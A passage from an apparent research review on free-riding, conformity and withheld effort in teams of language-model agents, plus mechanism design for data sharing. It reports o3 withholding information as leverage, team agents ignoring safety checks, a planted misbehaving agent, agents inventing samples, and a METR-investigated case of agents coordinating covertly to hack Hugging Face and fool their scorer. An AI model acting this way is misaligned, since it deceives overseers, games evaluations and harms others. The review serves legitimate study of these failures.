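| Public goods: group total | 2,566 | 9,299 | 5,514 | 12,830 |
| Public goods: implied share of tokens contributed | 0% | 66% | 29% | 100% |

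Agents in the discovery game explored more when they could see one another, but the game barely tests free-riding, because exploring earned the explorer a net reward of 24 − 8 = 16 in the same round, against 10 for the safe choice. A selfish agent that knew this would explore every time, whatever the others did. The only selfish reason to wait was not knowing the arm's value before somebody tried it. Even with no links, every agent received a report of the best reward found so far, so the links showed agents more of their peers' choices but gave them no more access to their peers' findings. The most likely reason for the rise to 97% is that agents copied a choice that happened to be rewarding.

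The public-goods game did give agents a real temptation to keep their tokens, and they contributed less when they could see more of their peers' choices. All the agents knew the pool's total even without links, so the drop came from seeing individual choices. The paper's explanation is imitation. An agent raised its next contribution by 0.38 tokens for each extra token in the average contribution of the peers it could see, and it hardly responded to the others. However, imitating an average makes contributions more alike without lowering the average, so something else must have pushed them down. Agents may have copied low contributors more readily than high ones. Alternatively, seeing a peer keep its tokens may have made doing the same seem more attractive, and only this would be free-riding.

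Contributions also depended on who could see whom. In networks with 40 links, agents contributed about 61% of their tokens when a few well-connected agents were at the centre, but only 35% when two tight clusters were joined by a narrow bridge. In two other networks, they contributed 60% and 53%. The paper suggests that low contributions became entrenched inside each cluster, but four networks are too few to show which feature was responsible.

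In theory, agents that can see each other's conduct can sustain exploration, because they can punish a shirker by stopping too. The language-model agents could also punish a low contributor only by contributing less themselves, which left everyone worse off. All the results come from one small model, so other models may respond differently.

### When a search has a price

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides the best evidence on how charging agents to search affects how much they search. Each of two agents had to choose from several options, one of which was unsafe. Only the other agent could find out which, by paying for a query and giving up a separate task worth 0.35 points.

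In one experiment, software played the partner, so that the pair was sure to succeed if the agent queried and sure to fail if it didn't. Success was worth 1 point in total, and the agent received a share α of it. If a query costs k, it pays the agent to query when

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k,$$

but the pair as a whole gains whenever 0.35 + k is below 1. At a price of 0.10, for example, a query is worth 0.55 points to the pair, but a selfish agent won't make it unless its share is above 45%. Malenfant tested nine prices from 0 to 0.40 and varied the agent's share separately.

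| Model | Queries when the agent would lose 0.05 | Queries at the break-even point | Queries when the agent would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the theory of selfish agents predicts. They declined to search when doing so would have helped the pair but left them worse off. Other models did search at a loss to themselves. Claude Fable 5 did so in 98% of such decisions and Opus in 46%, even though both could correctly identify which choice had the higher payoff for them. In some explanations, they acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping their partner from an unsafe choice.

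The same models behaved differently in the full game, where two copies of a model played each other. Malenfant calculates that a selfish agent would stop querying once the price passed 0.15, even if its partner always queried, while the pair would do better by querying up to a price of 0.30. Sol queried 99% of the time at 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40, so it mostly stopped roughly where the pair no longer gained, well above the selfish cutoff. Fable's rate had already fallen to 6% at 0.15. One of these set-ups alone is not enough to call either model a free-rider or a cooperator.

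Malenfant's experiment shows that a model can withhold a useful search because it alone has to pay for it. It doesn't test whether a model withholds a search because another agent might do it, since only one agent could find each fact. Malenfant also ran groups of up to ten agents, but in a ring where each could inform only the next, so even in larger groups no agent could take another's place.

### An experiment that could settle the question

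No published experiment appears to have varied both the price of a search and the number of agents that could do the same search instead. The sampling model makes precise predictions for such an experiment. Suppose the battery agents measure a material's capacity again, with the same numbers as before except for the price. Every measurement goes into the shared pool automatically, so an agent can't withhold its results.

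| Price of a measurement | Total from selfish agents, any group size | Best total for 4 agents | Best total for 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 120 | 240 | 480 |
| 1 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

Researchers would first test each model with a single agent working alone. The agent should take the number of measurements in the second column. If it takes far fewer or ignores the price, the model has a problem with exploration that could be mistaken for free-riding in a group. Researchers would then test the models that pass in groups of four and sixteen agents. If the agents free-ride, the group's total number of measurements should stay close to what one agent takes alone instead of rising towards the best total.

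The most informative step would be to change who pays. Suppose the four agents split the price of every measurement equally, whoever takes it. Agent i's loss is then

$$L_i = \frac{v\sigma^2}{M} + \frac{c}{n}\,M,$$

which is smallest at $M = \sigma\sqrt{nv/c}$, exactly the best total for the group. At a price of 1, selfish agents should double their total from 60 to 120, although the group as a whole pays the same price for each measurement and learns the same from it. An agent that was searching little because it had settled too early, or because it was copying its peers, would have no reason to change.

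Experiments with scripted peers could separate free-riding from conformity. Suppose three scripted agents each take the same number of measurements, at a price of 1, and the fourth agent knows this.

| Each scripted peer takes | A selfish agent takes | A conforming agent takes | An agent serving the group takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 5 | 105 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

When its peers search more, a selfish agent searches less and a conforming agent searches more. An agent serving the group also searches less, but from a much higher level, so researchers would need to measure how much each agent searches, as well as the direction of the change, to tell it from a selfish one.

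Each measurement should use up something the agent could otherwise use, such as tokens for a private task with its own reward. Researchers should also vary the wording, given how differently Sol and Fable behaved in Malenfant's two set-ups, and include groups that mix models, because copies with the same prompt tend to make the same choice. Three sizes of charge, three group sizes and two ways of charging make 15 conditions rather than 18, because a lone agent bears the full charge either way. With 20 groups in each condition, testing one model would take 300 groups and 2,460 agent runs. The study of observation links used about 216,000 model calls, so this experiment would be of ordinary size unless each run needed very many calls.

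## When a team of language models underperforms, is withheld effort the cause?

A team can achieve less than its members could separately, even if they all work as hard as they can. Psychologists faced this problem long before there were teams of AI agents. In results published in 1913, the French engineer Max Ringelmann compared how hard men pulled on a rope alone and in groups. Eight men pulling together produced about half the sum of their individual forces. Some of them may have slackened, but they may also have pulled at slightly different moments, and the total force alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

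In 1979, the psychologists Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins found a way to separate the effects of reduced effort and poor coordination. They had students shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones that played loud noise. Sometimes a student shouted with others, and sometimes the student only believed that others were shouting. In the second case, the student had no one to coordinate with, so any drop in volume had to come from reduced effort.

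| Group size | Volume per person in a real group, relative to shouting alone | Volume per person in an imaginary group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 82% |
| 6 | 36% | 74% |

In groups of six, reduced effort accounted for 26 of the 64 percentage points lost. The other 38 came from poor coordination, such as shouting at slightly different times. Two years later, the same researchers reported that students stopped slacking if they believed the experimenters could measure each person's shouting.

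AI researchers have borrowed the names of these effects for language models, but usually without the comparison that made the 1979 experiment informative.

### Thirty agents with one answer

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much independent evidence each additional agent brings to a team. They convert a team of N agents into an effective team size,

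$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers. It is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The formula comes from survey statistics. If the battery agents' measurements all inherit part of their error from the same faulty simulation, the average of N measurements is only as accurate as the average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. With thirty agents and a correlation of 0.8, the effective size is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.8), or about 1.24.

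| Correlation | Effective size of 5 agents | Effective size of 30 agents | Limit as the team grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the main experiments, up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B each answered a question alone, then revised their answers twice after reading all the others. The effective size of these teams was limited to about 1.2 on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on a set of maths problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that thirty debating agents gave no more variety of answers than one agent on MMLU-Hard, one of the multiple-choice sets.

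All of this can happen without any agent holding back. On MMLU-Hard, the correlation was already about 0.97 before the agents read one another's answers, because copies of one model tend to answer a question the same way. All thirty agents answered in all three rounds. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe their law as a measure of redundancy.

The main measure of effective team size is based on the entropy of the team's answers, so it can't exceed four on a question with four options, however many agents take part. It equals one whenever all the members give the same answer, whether right or wrong. On the maths problems, debate raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.78, but it also corrected more answers than it spoiled, for a net gain of 8 percentage points. Some of the lost variety therefore came from agents correcting their mistakes.

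The study's control conditions reveal more about how peers affect one another. In one, each agent reread its own earlier answer instead of its peers' answers, and in another, it read answers to unrelated questions. A second look raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and real debate came within 3 points of that result. But on the maths problems, thirty agents without real peers had an effective size of about 6, compared with 1.8 for agents that debated. Reading peers' answers made the agents more alike, which is evidence of conformity. Only teams that mixed different models escaped the low limit, which again suggests that the problem is similarity rather than withheld effort.

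### Agreeing with peers who don't exist

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) is a closer parallel to the imaginary shouting groups. Shehata and Li gave one model a problem and a description of up to five other models that had supposedly agreed on an answer. There was no live team, so messages couldn't get lost and work couldn't be duplicated. The study covered three models, three benchmarks and 22,500 runs.

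When GPT-5.4 faced two simulated peers, its accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants; from 100% to 23% on SWE-bench, a set of software faults to fix; and from 98% to 9% on a benchmark of long conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also vulnerable to the peers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never yielded to them.

Shehata and Li call this "cognitive loafing", and their experiment does show that changing only the description of a model's peers can change its answer. But while the students in the 1979 experiment heard nothing from their imaginary partners, the models' imaginary partners supplied an answer that the researchers made sure was wrong. A model that worked hard and then accepted that answer would score as low as one that never tried.

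Shehata and Li's own audit of the models' reasoning suggests that many of the failures were of the first kind. In one condition with two simulated peers, the reasoning was valid in 68% of runs but the final answer was right in only 23%. In many of these runs, the model had evidently done the work and then discarded the result, so it saved no effort. In another case, swapping the order of two peers raised accuracy from 37% to 61%, which is hard to explain as a wish to save effort, since the same two peers were present both times.

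Some models disengaged from the task instead of adopting the wrong answer, which is more like loafing. A cleaner test would tell the model that others are working on the same problem, but show it none of their answers, and count the tokens it uses for reasoning.

Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found behaviour closer to loafing in live teams. The teams built software, including a system for prioritising patients with suspected sepsis, and wrote consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check whether the finished system was safe. They were also more likely to ignore problems, explain them away or treat them as somebody else's responsibility. Having agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help, but appointing one agent as safety lead did.

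Naming one agent to do a job should help in a volunteer's dilemma, because it removes everyone's reason to wait. But it would work equally well if the agents weren't trying to save effort and simply assumed that checking was not part of their role. Jones attributes much of the gap to this diffusion of responsibility. To show free-riding, an experiment would also have to show that the agents check more when checking takes less effort.

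### Withholding information that is free to send

The experiment by Yadav and colleagues, in which o3 treated information as a bargaining chip, removed the cost of helping altogether.

Each of ten copies of a model had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four of a hundred pieces of information. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents could send as many requests and replies as they liked over 20 rounds, and were told to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue. A scripted team that always asked, answered and submitted its work promptly completed 204 tasks. o3 completed 34, or 17% of that total, while the weaker o3-mini completed 103, or 50%. Across eight models, general ability barely correlated with performance, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

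The researchers also had software handle one side of the exchange at a time. If the team scores poorly when software answers the requests, that points to inability. A poor score when software makes the requests suggests that the agents are withholding information.

They also tried three changes to the original set-up. One gave agents a three-line procedure for requesting everything they needed, sending whatever others requested, and submitting tasks immediately. Another paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, compared with $10,000 for a completed task. The third hid the other agents' revenue, system messages, and the agent's notes from earlier rounds. The table gives all the results as percentages of the scripted team's output.

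| Model | Original set-up | Software answers requests | Software makes requests | With procedure | With bonus | With revenue hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 89 | 99 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 80 | 91 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 92 | 17 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 76 | 71 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 95 | 19 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 26 | 86 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
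| o3 | 17 | 95 | 15 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 14 | 30 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied information readily but was poor at asking for it. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini had the opposite pattern, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models were able to cooperate but withheld information.

It is doubtful that o3-mini underperformed because it withheld effort. Its output dropped from 50% to 17% when software took over requesting information, although a model that is merely unwilling to share should do no worse when it has less to do. In the original set-up, it had answered 95% of requests. The automated requests may have been the problem, because every round the software asked every listed holder for every missing piece. An agent that could keep up with its peers' occasional requests might not keep up with so many. The evidence of withholding is stronger for o3,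 whose private notes discussed withholding and leverage. Even so, in the original set-up it submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it already had all the information, which reduced its own revenue as well as the group's.

The bonus had its largest effect on o3, nearly tripling its output. Without a bonus, a purely selfish agent has no reason to send or withhold information, so even a small bonus should be enough to make it send. But o3 still reached only 49%, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5-mini improved more with the three-line procedure than with the bonus, even though the procedure didn't change any agent's payoff. It may have been unsure what "cooperate" required, which is much easier to fix than selfishness.

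Hiding revenue helped some models and hurt others. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing peers' revenue encouraged competition. But the condition that hid revenue also removed the agents' notes and system messages, so we can't tell which change mattered.

Since o3 withheld information that was already free to send, making effort cheaper would not have been a remedy.

### Agents that stall in larger teams

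Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied teams of agents with different interests. Each agent served a different user, and the users shared a resource, such as a compute budget or a clinic's calendar. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served all the users. They ran 77 scenarios in four environments, usually 20 times each.

| Environment | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
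|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing jobs on a shared token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes waiting for a shared testing system | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The third shows how often the clinic both gave the urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who gave up their slot. All the teams in the table could exchange messages. In the fourth environment, agents placed group orders and bookings, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

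Many agents in the token-budget environment never did anything. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, those shares fell to 10% and 25%. The average number of active agents in a Sonnet 5 team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6, even though four times as many users needed help. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop.

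Idleness made little sense for a selfish agent here, though an idle agent might look like a free-rider. Each agent had its own user's jobs to run, and no other agent would run them. The budget was too small to cover everyone's jobs, and an agent that waited left its user with nothing, so a selfish agent should have started its jobs as early as possible and overspent.

The low scores also had causes other than stalling. In the researchers' statistical analysis, large teams' lower scores were associated with low participation and late starts, but especially with budget spent on jobs that never finished.

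Deciding whose jobs mattered most was the only task that the agents could leave to one another. Adding a leader, which had no jobs of its own and directed the other agents, improved the results at every team size. When the researchers told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. But in the environment with the shared testing system, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the order of priority. This suggests that they had lacked information about priorities rather than withheld effort, since knowing the order didn't make it any less work to follow.

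The group orders failed because of poor coordination, much like Ringelmann's men pulling at different moments. In at least 94% of the orders that went through, the user's request had reached the inbox of the agent that placed the order. But that agent had read the request before paying in only 47–67% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, it honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. The information had already been gathered and sent, so more effort from the sender wouldn't have helped.

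At the clinic, some agents seemed to give up early. When Opus 5 failed to book a patient whose details had arrived in several calls, the responsible agent had all the relevant facts by its last action in 57% of cases. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a place on a waiting list or self-care advice instead of an appointment. The researchers then told every agent to book a same-day visit, to use information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5 teams' success rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, although the coordinator apparently didn't have these instructions. The agents were willing to do the work once they knew that the alternatives were unacceptable.

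Token use also counts against withheld effort as a general explanation. In one pass through the public benchmark's 74 scenarios, Opus 5 teams that could talk processed about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens used across all arrangements. That was more than the coordinator, the silent teams and the solo agents combined, yet the teams that could talk still did worse than the coordinator.

### Pairs that don't check each other's work

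Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent could usually solve. In one condition, an agent saw the whole puzzle. In the other, two copies each saw half and had to talk. The collaboration tax is the difference between the average scores,

$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}},$$

so a model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.7 as a pair has a tax of 0.2. The puzzles included finding routes, answering questions about relationships and satisfying sets of constraints. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo score. Every model lost most on the spatial puzzles and least on the constraint puzzles.

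Failed conversations had four typical faults. Agents stated facts that neither had seen, didn't ask for facts they lacked, didn't combine the two halves before answering, or accepted their partner's answer without working it out again. Sun and colleagues wrote an instruction to prevent each fault and measured how much of the tax the instructions recovered.

| Instructions given to the pair | Share of the tax recovered (± margin of error) |
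|---|---|
| All four | 38% ± 14 |
| All except "use only stated facts" | 28% ± 15 |
| All except "ask your partner" | 18% ± 13 |
| All except "combine both halves" | 36% ± 14 |
| All except "work out the answer again" | 10% ± 13 |

The instruction to work out the answer again seems to have mattered most, though the margins of error are wide. Accepting a partner's answer unchecked is the behaviour in this study that looks most like loafing. But the comparison with solo work is uneven, because the researchers always made the solo agent review its own answer. An agent that skips an optional check in a pair might also skip it alone. Sun and colleagues report, however, that the review added little to solo scores. The agents also lost nothing by checking, so the experiment can't show whether an agent that skips the check is saving work or trusting its partner too much.

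Inability explains at least part of the tax, since weaker models lost more. Pairs with one strong member confirm this. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.35 and two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87, while a pair with one of each averaged 0.73. The stronger partner made up for most, but not all, of the weaker one's failings.

### A team with a planted bad member

If one agent stops doing its share, its teammates may notice and compensate. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested this with four copies of GPT-5.4 mini, which had three minutes to prepare and serve soup in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. A hidden instruction made one of them misbehave about 30% of the time. Depending on the condition, it promised to do one job and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left ingredients on tables far from where the others needed them. The experiment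 can't show how often agents would misbehave in these ways without the instruction.

Across 720 games, teammates named the culprit in at least 88% of the games in each condition, but they found it harder to say what was wrong. Someone named the culprit and described the problem in the same message in 61% of games with the promise-breaker and 31% of games with misplaced ingredients. Heo and colleagues argue that teams recover only when someone does both in one message. The evidence is weak, because teams facing misplaced ingredients averaged 4.7 soups in games where someone named the culprit and 5.0 where someone also described the problem. Even that difference may have arisen because teams that were doing well anyway found the problem easier to describe.

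The promise-breaker's teammates often did its work themselves. In 48% of their corrective messages, the teammate changed its own plan instead of telling the promise-breaker what to do. With ordinary monitoring, teams with a promise-breaker served 6.7 soups on average, compared with 8.0 for healthy teams. A user who saw only the number of soups could easily miss that one agent was unreliable, so a good team result doesn't prove that every agent contributed.

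Heo and colleagues also told the other agents to identify whoever was causing a breakdown. This raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8 when an agent was misplacing ingredients, but reduced it from 8.0 to 5.0 in healthy teams. Under the same instruction, teams with a promise-breaker served 6.5 soups, more than the healthy teams. If monitoring had only taken up time, the healthy teams should still have served more. Looking for a nonexistent culprit seems to have done extra damage, probably because innocent agents stopped working to answer accusations.

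### Agents that gave up their own success

Some agents have contributed more to their group than was in their own interest. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examined an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A first-person account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn how to fool the program scoring them. Several agents that volunteered ended their runs early as a result. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) also reported that METR had documented agents giving up their own chances for the group's benefit.

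This information was a public good in the economic sense, since one agent made a sacrifice to get it and all the agents could use it. The agents also pressed one another to volunteer, so peer pressure can raise contributions as well as lower them. These cases show that generosity between agents can be bad for everyone else, because the group was trying to find a better way to cheat. They are individual cases, though, and don't show how common such sacrifices are.

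### How to find the cause

To diagnose a particular team, researchers should start with a solo baseline in which one agent gets the whole team's token budget. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrates why the budgets need to match. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the study, reports that a coordinated team found 266 software flaws while agents working separately found 21. But the team used about 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents, and around half of its discoveries were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods used roughly as many tokens per flaw.

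If the lone agent does as badly as the team, the agents probably lack the ability to do the task. If it does better while the team uses its whole budget, the team is probably duplicating work or coordinating badly. Withheld effort is a serious possibility when the team does worse than the lone agent and leaves much of its budget unused. Even then, some of the unused budget may reflect efficiency, as it did for the battery agents that needed only 30 measurements each instead of 60.

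Next, researchers should vary how much an agent gives up by contributing. They could spread the charge for each search over the whole team, as in the proposed experiment with the battery agents, and see whether the agents then search more. It also helps to include a condition in which agents give up nothing by contributing, because if they still withhold effort, as o3 did, there must be a different explanation. The size of the sacrifice can affect how models behave. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more consideration for other models when helping meant giving up less.

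One way to test for diffusion of responsibility is to make each agent's contribution identifiable. The shared report could label each finding with the name of the agent that made it, without changing any agent's payoff. An agent that responds only to its payoff should put in the same effort as before, provided it expects no later reward or punishment. An agent that does less because nobody can tell who did what should work harder, as the students did in the shouting experiments. The labels should be visible to the user but not to the other agents. Otherwise the agents may imitate one another, and the test will mix the effect of imitation with the effect of being identifiable.

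Finally, researchers can replace one agent with a script that does its job perfectly. The other agents' reactions are as informative as the team's score, because free-riders should do less and imitators should follow the script, as with the battery agents' scripted peers. If the team's score rises by much more than the script's own contribution, the replaced agent was impeding the others. If replacing each agent in turn hardly helps, the problem is probably how the agents exchange information.

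| Likely cause | Alone, at matched cost | Same charge spread over the team | Contributions labelled for the user | One perfect teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Works normally | Contributes more | Little change | Contributes less |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Works normally | Little change | Contributes more | May contribute less |
| Conformity | Works normally | Little change | Little change | Moves towards the teammate's choices |
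| Idleness learned in training | May be idle alone too | Little change | Little change | Stays idle |
| Inability | Does badly | Little change | Little change | Team gains mainly from the teammate's own work |
| Poor coordination | Does well | Little change | Little change | Team gains little unless it replaced the bottleneck |

A team can underperform for more than one of these reasons at once. GPT-4.1-mini did badly on both halves of Yadav and colleagues' test, so fixing one problem would have left the other. Researchers should therefore run each comparison separately before combining any. They should also record each agent's work as well as the team's score, because the score may not show that an agent was idle if a teammate made up for it.

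## What payments would make gathering and reporting information worthwhile?

A payment can get the four selfish battery agents to gather the 120 samples that would be best for the group instead of 60. When the pool holds 120 samples, one more reduces each agent's loss by 3600/120² = 0.25, so it is worth 0.75 to the others. Suppose an agent receives 0.75 for every sample it adds. A sample that used to cost the agent 1 now costs it 0.25, and it keeps sampling until its own benefit has fallen to that level:

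$$\frac{3600}{M^2} = 1 - 0.75, \qquad M = 120.$$

Economists call this a Pigouvian subsidy, after Arthur Pigou. With n agents, the right payment is (n − 1)/n of the price of a sample, which is 0.94 for sixteen agents and 0.99 for a hundred. Small errors in the payment therefore matter more in large groups. If a hundred agents receive 0.98 of the price instead of 0.99, they stop at about 424 samples instead of 600. If they receive the full price, sampling is free to them and they have no reason to stop.

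### Who pays?

The payments total 90. The simplest way to fund them is for each of the other three agents to pay 0.25 for every sample an agent takes. Every agent then bears a quarter of the cost of every sample, as in the proposed experiment on language models. Payments made and received cancel out across the four agents, and each agent loses 60 instead of 75.

If all four agents, including the one that took the sample, split the bill for the subsidies equally, the sampler pays back a quarter of its own 0.75 subsidy. Its net price is then 0.44, and the group stops at about 91 samples.

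Researchers have designed similar payments for federated learning, in which several parties train one model without sharing their raw data. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (2026) builds on a scheme by Murhekar and colleagues. In that scheme, payments sum to zero, and any equilibrium where everyone contributes maximises a chosen measure of the group's welfare. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) uses the same framework for parties whose data differ. In both papers, an agent's payment depends on how much each agent contributed, so someone must be able to measure those contributions.

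Everybody also has to join. If one battery company stays out but can still read the report, the other three will gather about 104 samples, the best total for three. The outsider then loses only 35, compared with 60 as a member. If only members can read the report, a company that stays out would lose 120, so it has a good reason to join.

### When only the total is visible

Now suppose nobody can tell which agent did what. The main result of *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) is that if pay depends only on total output and the team hands out exactly what it produces, no way of dividing the output makes efficient effort by every member an equilibrium. Border (2004) gives a full proof in a set of course notes with the same title.

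Suppose the four agents sell their report, and each is working at the efficient level, where a little less effort would save it 1 and reduce the revenue by 1. If revenue falls by 1, nobody knows who slacked, so to deter all four, the rule has to cut each agent's pay by at least 1, or 4 in total. But the team has only 1 less to hand out, so the cuts can't add up to 4.

The same thing happens in the sampling example if payments depend smoothly on the size of the pool and add up to zero. An extra sample changes the four payments by amounts that cancel out, so on average the agents have no more reason to sample than before. Any equilibrium in which all four sample still has a total of 60.

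Payments can fix this if one agent can do all the work. Suppose the other three companies each pay agent A 0.25 for every sample in the pool. Adding the 120th sample then earns A 0.75 in payments and 0.25 from its own improved estimate, so A takes all 120 samples itself. The others take none, and each company loses 60. In effect, the other companies hire A as a contractor. This works because the samples are interchangeable and A's price per sample never rises, so it won't help a team that needs several agents' separate skills.

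Holmstrom's solution is to stop requiring that the budget balance. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. The battery companies could similarly post deposits and forfeit them to an outsider if the pool has fewer than 120 samples. An agent gains 20 by skipping its 30 samples, so any deposit above 20 would deter it.

A deposit of 25, however, leaves a second equilibrium in which the agents gather only 60 samples and forfeit their deposits. An agent that alone took the 60 more samples needed to save everyone's deposit would end up 5 worse off. A deposit above 30 removes that equilibrium. The outsider profits if the group just misses its target, so it must not be able to affect the pool.

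Holmstrom saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who are separate from their workers. This is even easier for a developer training a team of agents, because training rewards aren't money, so the developer can give every agent the full team reward. Difference rewards also don't have to add up to what the team earned.

### Paying with data instead of money

Companies may be unwilling or legally unable to pay one another for data, but they can withhold it. Chen and colleagues prove that a simple rule achieves the group optimum if agents can't invent samples. An agent that submits 30 samples gets everyone else's, and an agent that submits fewer gets nothing. An agent's loss is then 60 if it submits 30 samples and 120 if it doesn't.

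Unlike that rule, the contract in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* doesn't require anyone to work out the right threshold first. Each pair of agents swaps equal amounts of data, up to the size of the smaller collection. If all four battery agents hold 20 samples each, an agent that drops one of its own also loses one from each of the other three. The contract therefore quadruples an agent's private return on a sample, and the agents have no reason to cut back as long as each has 30 or fewer.

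An agent gets nothing extra for collecting more than the others, so any common level from 15 to 30 is an equilibrium. The paper proves that every agent does at least as well at the highest equilibrium as at any other, and shows how to compute that equilibrium quickly. An organiser could therefore ask the agents for their costs and benefits and announce the highest equilibrium level. If the organiser could enforce that level, the agents would have no reason to lie.

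The contract also shifts work away from an agent with an unusually high stake. When agent A cared four times as much about errors as the others, it gathered all 120 samples under free sharing. Under fair exchange, all four agents would gather 30 each at the highest equilibrium. The total is still 120, short of the planner's 159. A's loss falls from 240 to 150, while each of the others' losses rises from 30 to 60.

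*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, by Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, has a more demanding aim, which is to collect as much data as the agents can be induced to provide. The server controls the accuracy of the model that each agent receives, in three stages:

1. Up to the amount of data an agent would have collected on its own, the agent gets a model trained only on its own data.
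2. Beyond that amount, each extra sample improves the agent's model by slightly more than the sample costs.
3. Once the model is as accurate as one trained on everybody's data, further samples earn no special reward.

In equilibrium, everybody reaches the third stage and receives the full model, so the server never has to carry out its threat to give anyone a worse one. But the agents are no better off than if they had worked alone, because the server has used up their entire gain from sharing to get more data. For the battery agents, this means that each would keep sampling until

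$$\frac{3600}{4m} + m = 120,$$

which gives m ≈ 112. That is nearly four times what is best for them.

| Rule for the four battery agents | Samples each | Total | Loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sharing | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Payment of 0.75 per sample, funded by the others | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| All the data for anyone who submits 30 samples | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| Fair exchange | 15 to 30 | 60 to 120 | 75 to 60 |
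| Accuracy shaping | 112 | 448 | 120 |

Whether 448 samples is too many depends on who else benefits. Karimireddy and colleagues' main example is self-driving cars, where better models protect other road users as well as the companies that collected the data, so a designer might reasonably want more data than the companies do. Accuracy shaping can also make possible a project that no agent would attempt alone, although there is still an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

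The basic version assumes the server knows each agent's costs. A second version covers unknown costs, but in it the server has to give up some of its data to get honest answers. Both versions assume the samples are genuine.

### Invented samples

Every rule so far depends on the number of samples an agent submits, but a language model can invent plausible measurements with almost no effort. If the pool pays 0.75 per sample, an agent can invent thousands. If access to the pool requires 30 samples, an agent can submit 30 invented ones, receive 90 real ones, and leave the invented ones out of its own estimate.

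A quick check for strange values won't help much. Suppose an agent takes 3 real measurements, fits a normal distribution to them and draws another 27 from it. The 30 numbers look plausible but contain only three samples' worth of information. The agent collects 3 samples and can use 93, so its loss is about 42. If the other three agents average all 120 numbers without knowing that 27 are fake, their squared error rises from 30 to about 104. Sampling adds 30 to each agent's loss, for a total of about 134, which is worse than working alone.

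Copying does less damage than inventing data. If an agent resubmits another agent's 30 samples as its own, the honest agents' squared error is 45. The organiser can also make copying difficult by keeping submissions secret until everybody has sent theirs. Secrecy doesn't stop agents from inventing data, and the organiser has to compare different agents' reports to detect that.

### Scoring one report against another

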